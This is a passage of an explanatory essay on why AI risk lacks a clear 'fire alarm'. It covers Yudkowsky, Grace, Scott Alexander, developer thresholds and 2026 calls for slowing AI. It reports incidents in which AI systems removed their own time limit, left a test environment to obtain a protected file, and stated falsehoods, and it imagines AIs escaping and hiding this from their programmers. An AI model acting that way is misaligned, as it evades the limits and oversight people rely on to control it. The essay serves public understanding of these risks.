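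### Why gradual is not the same as safe

The Stanford panel also said that AI gets better gradually, and the AI Futures Project agrees. Its forecast shows very fast growth without jumps. It compares this growth to Mount Everest, where every point is about as high as the point a millimetre away, but "you still wouldn't want to ski down it".

Whether gradual change leaves enough time depends on how long people take to respond. Suppose that a measure of machines' skill at breaking into computer networks doubles every six months, and that hospitals need two years to strengthen their defences. Two years is four doublings, so the hospitals must start by the time machines reach one-sixteenth of the dangerous level, or about 6%. If the measure doubled only every five years, they could wait until it reached 76%. Progress is gradual in both of these invented cases, but in the fast one the hospitals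 must start while the machines still look harmless and are far from dangerous.

The group uses Covid as its historical example. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. One extrapolated the growth in cases and expected a pandemic. The other thought the very bad scenarios unlikely, because most of the world, most of the time, does not change very quickly. The second camp's rule is usually a good one, and the group admits that it could have picked a scare that came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. It argues only that being very unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to act as if it were safe.

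### The room full of smoke

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long worked on the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2017 that people who wait for a clear sign of AGI will wait too long. His essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, relies on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. The experimenters then released white smoke through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room, according to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico.

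Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Others sat with two actors, who, according to a textbook from Macmillan, glanced up at the smoke and went back to their questionnaires. Only 10% of these students reported it. In five of eight groups of three real participants, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

If each person in a group of three had independently had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one of them would have reported it 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups. Eight groups is a small sample, but chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large. Later research on bystanders found a similar effect. *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident* says researchers have confirmed many times that people are less likely to help when others are present, and cites a review of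 105 studies. But those studies were about people who could help a victim, whereas the students in the smoke were themselves in danger.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky. People try to seem calm while checking how others react, so everyone sees a room full of calm people. A fire alarm lets them leave without looking foolish, because everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it. It has this effect even though most alarms are false, which makes an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. Yudkowsky claims that AGI will have no equivalent, and that people will always be able to argue about what the signs of its approach mean.

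Part of the evidence is historical. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. If the people who went on to achieve these things didn't see them coming, others had little chance of doing so. These are selected cases, and Yudkowsky grants that plenty of people who said "fifty years" were right. But he argues that a breakthrough two years away can feel the same as one fifty years away to somebody who doesn't yet know how to achieve it.

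He also describes asking a panel of well-known AI researchers, who had mostly agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said putting away clean dishes without breaking any, and the other said scoring 80% or 90% on Levesque's pronoun puzzles. Going by the dates in Kocijan and colleagues' history, the second forecast was apparently right, but only by about a year. The silence is more revealing than the answers, because people who are sure what machines will be unable to do in thirty years ought to have some idea of their limits over the next two.

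Yudkowsky, unlike many people who worry about AI, partly defends the AI effect. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires, so the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Like Bailey, he thought people were right to be less impressed by chess after Deep Blue won. He thought AlphaGo was different because its methods were more general, but anyone could still say that Go had turned out to be easy, and nobody could prove them wrong. People reasonably correct their opinion of a test after a machine passes it, but this also keeps any test from serving as an alarm.

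He adds that some leading researchers had said they would believe AGI was near once they could see how to build it, once their work stopped feeling difficult, or once a machine impressed them in ways that still felt magical. But people paid to work at the frontier will always find the work difficult. And if Turing was right that we see little intelligence in what we can explain, the engineers who built the machine will be the last to find it magical.

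The lack of an agreed sign is weak evidence that AGI is far away, because there would probably be no agreed sign even if AGI were near. This does not show that AGI is near, or that it would be dangerous.

### How people respond to real alarms

Grace (2021), who studies forecasts about AI, accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious but doubts that they need anything like a fire alarm to overcome it. For one thing, people often ignore fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the people sitting among actors stayed in their seats while an alarm rang. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

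Grace thinks that when alarms do work, it is usually for simpler reasons than common knowledge. They wake people up or make an unbearable noise. In a school or dormitory, someone in authority has decided beforehand that everyone must leave, so leaving isn't a sign of fear.

Grace also points out that people have acted on many dangers without any single moment of agreement. Concern about the ozone layer began with a few scientists. A 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences strengthened their case, and national bans on the responsible chemicals followed. Worries about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, spread from a small group of biologists to a conference at Asilomar, while other scientists objected throughout. Hiroshima comes closest to an alarm in Grace's list, but Japan had still not surrendered when the US bombed Nagasaki three days later.

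On this view, embarrassment slows a group down but does not paralyse it. One person mentions a smell, another agrees, and a third goes to look. This is a better description of how people deal with most risks, and it removes Yudkowsky's choice between acting now and never acting. It is less comforting if the danger grows quickly, and Grace admits that the usual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge".

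### When nothing seems scary

The warning signs Yudkowsky discussed were mostly achievements. In his September 2024 Astral Codex Ten essay *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who later worked on the AI Futures Project's reply, asks how people react to signs of danger. He writes that in 2010 it was easy to say what a dangerous AI would do: lie to users to achieve its goals, do things its makers never intended, change its own code to gain power, or break out of its test environment. By 2024 AI systems had done something resembling each of these, and hardly anyone was frightened.

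| What people once feared | What happened | How people explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Lying to users | Chatbots state falsehoods, including invented references | A side effect of training, called "hallucination" |
| Acting against its makers' wishes | Microsoft's Bing declared love to a reporter and urged him to leave his wife | Funny, and more like a bug than a revolt |
| Changing its own code to escape limits | A research program from the Japanese company Sakana removed its own time limit | A quirk of how its makers had set it up |
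| Breaking out of a test | OpenAI's model o1 got a protected file by going outside the area meant for the test | A badly configured test, and the model had orders to get the file |

Alexander sees the same pattern in milestones such as chess, conversation and poetry, and offers three explanations for why people dismissed each one. Intelligence may be unexpectedly easy to imitate without having it, human pride may be to blame, as Tesler thought, or intelligence may always consist of parts that do not look intelligent, as McDermott had argued. He accepts all three. A single advance usually looks like a trick, while a long run of them makes the critics look evasive. Considering the whole history, though, he leans towards the last explanation.

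He then imagines a future in which everyone knows that AI systems sometimes try to escape, manipulate their users and hide this from their programmers, and everyone treats it as a routine problem for the security department. He concludes that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". He can't say that this reaction would be a mistake, since it would have been silly to panic over invented references, but the reaction makes it hard to draw a red line.

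### When it is right to explain an incident away

Some of the explanations were correct. Jimmy Koppel, whom Alexander quotes, found that the program in the Sakana case worked by showing a language model an error message and asking for a fix. The error was that time had run out, so the model removed the time limit. It would have done that whether or not it had any tendency to seek power, so the incident is almost no evidence of one. A false statement is only a lie if the speaker knows it is false. Alexander cites research suggesting that models do, in some sense, know this, but it is a stretch to say that they know it every time they make a mistake.

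Yudkowsky argued that the first impressive achievements will be the ones that are easiest to fake. By the same reasoning, the first frightening incidents will tend to be false alarms from careless tests, which are the easiest way to produce something that looks frightening.

Lakatos's standard for changing a theory, that the change should predict something new, also applies to explanations of AI incidents. If a faulty set-up caused the behaviour, repairing the set-up should stop it. "It is only following its training" would fit any behaviour, so nobody can use it to predict whether the next incident will be harmless.

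A mundane cause does not make a behaviour's effects smaller. Koppel's account shows that the Sakana program did not want more time, but not that it was safe, because a system that treats a limit as an error to fix could treat a safety limit in the same way. Similarly, a configuration mistake explains how o1 got its file, but real computer networks are full of such mistakes. OpenAI called the behaviour benign while noting that it reflected elements of power seeking, and both descriptions can be true, since the model had gathered extra resources when its goal proved impossible.

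Explanations that are each plausible can also be unlikely to all be true. Suppose ten unrelated incidents each have a 90% chance of being only a flaw in the test. The chance that all ten are flaws is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one was a real warning. The chance of a real warning could be a good deal lower in practice, because laboratories copy one another's methods and mistakes, and so incidents are seldom independent. Someone should still keep a list, because a person who judges each case separately and then forgets it will never notice the combined probability.

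### What happened in 2025 and 2026

In the June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described with approval how people get used to AI. Altman wrote that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the least that anyone expects. In Altman's example, people who had been amazed that AI could write a good paragraph were soon asking when it would write a good novel. This supports Alexander's account of achievements, though Altman sells AI and has an interest in making its progress sound gentle. It is little evidence of whether people get used to dangers too.

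In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown the same month, and Axios (December 2026) reports that Altman backed the call. Amodei still opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed laws that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much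 stronger model helps to build the next one.

Many of the people who raised the alarm about AI work with it every day, and they kept calling it AI throughout. This is a serious problem for the idea that people stop worrying as AI becomes ordinary.

Yudkowsky's forecast has held up only in part. He expected that fear of looking foolish would keep people quiet until very near the end. By late 2026, the head of a leading AI company could call for a slowdown and have rivals agree in public, which is hard to reconcile with his forecast unless the end really is near. He was right that there would be no consensus. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that companies shape for their own benefit. Yudkowsky also imagined that critics in the last years before AGI would point out that no AI was writing computer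 science papers or holding a sensible conversation, but machines now do both and critics make other arguments.

Alexander's prediction is harder to judge, because it was about what machines do, and the surge in September followed a person's resignation. *AISN #81* also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% while judging current models to be low-risk. Those views are consistent, but they mean that much of the fear was about the next machines, and people may still dismiss each thing the present ones do. Grace had suggested that a respected figure's public warning works more like a fire alarm than any technical advance does, because somebody else takes responsibility for the judgement. That fits September well, though it also means that the alarm's timing depended on when one person chose to resign.

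### Alarms built in advance

Grace points out that people build fire alarms. Somebody chose how much smoke would set off the siren and told everyone to leave when they heard it. They did this long before there was a fire, when being cautious embarrassed nobody. A person can do the same alone by saying, "I'm not worried yet, but if that happens, I'll act."

For AI, this means defining the threshold by a fixed criterion, tied to a capability or a harm, and stating what will follow. The phrase "when AGI arrives" does not meet this standard. Toner (2026) recommends naming the particular milestone that is supposed to change things and explaining why, and gives fully automated AI research as an example. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with most others in this debate about how dangerous AI is, but they also want to measure thresholds. Their guide describes a plan to turn their system for testing AI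 agents into an early warning system that would show when agents have become capable enough to transform a given field.

Some developers have set thresholds for themselves. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets one for AI that improves AI. A model counts as "Critical" if, for example, it brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI says it would then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Comparing with 2024 keeps the standard fixed, as "today" did in GovAI's survey question.

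The threshold could still fail, most likely because somebody redefines it when a model reaches it. The framework gives the step from OpenAI's model o1 to its successor o3 as an example of a generation, but the company names its own models and decides what counts as an equivalent step. If a halt would cost billions, managers could conclude in good faith that the latest model was only an update. This would repeat the AI effect, with managers denying that the model was "a real generation" much as people deny that a machine has "real intelligence". The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so a rival's decision could weaken the response even if the threshold stayed the same.

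This sign also comes late. By the time the company could be sure that five times the 2024 pace had lasted four months, it would already have made twenty months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace. An earlier sign would give more time but would cause more false alarms, which can make people take later alarms less seriously. Grace recalls fleeing an Oxford dormitory so many times in quick succession that by the last alarm the thought of fire hardly worried her.

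Kurzweil and Kapor guarded against redefinition in their bet by agreeing that neither could change the rules alone. A developer could similarly let an outside body hold the definition, make the measurement and approve any change, and could publish the old threshold beside the new one whenever the threshold changed. Crossing some thresholds could release money to protect hospitals and power grids instead of triggering a halt. That protection would be worth having even if the alarm proved false, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic restrictions would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.
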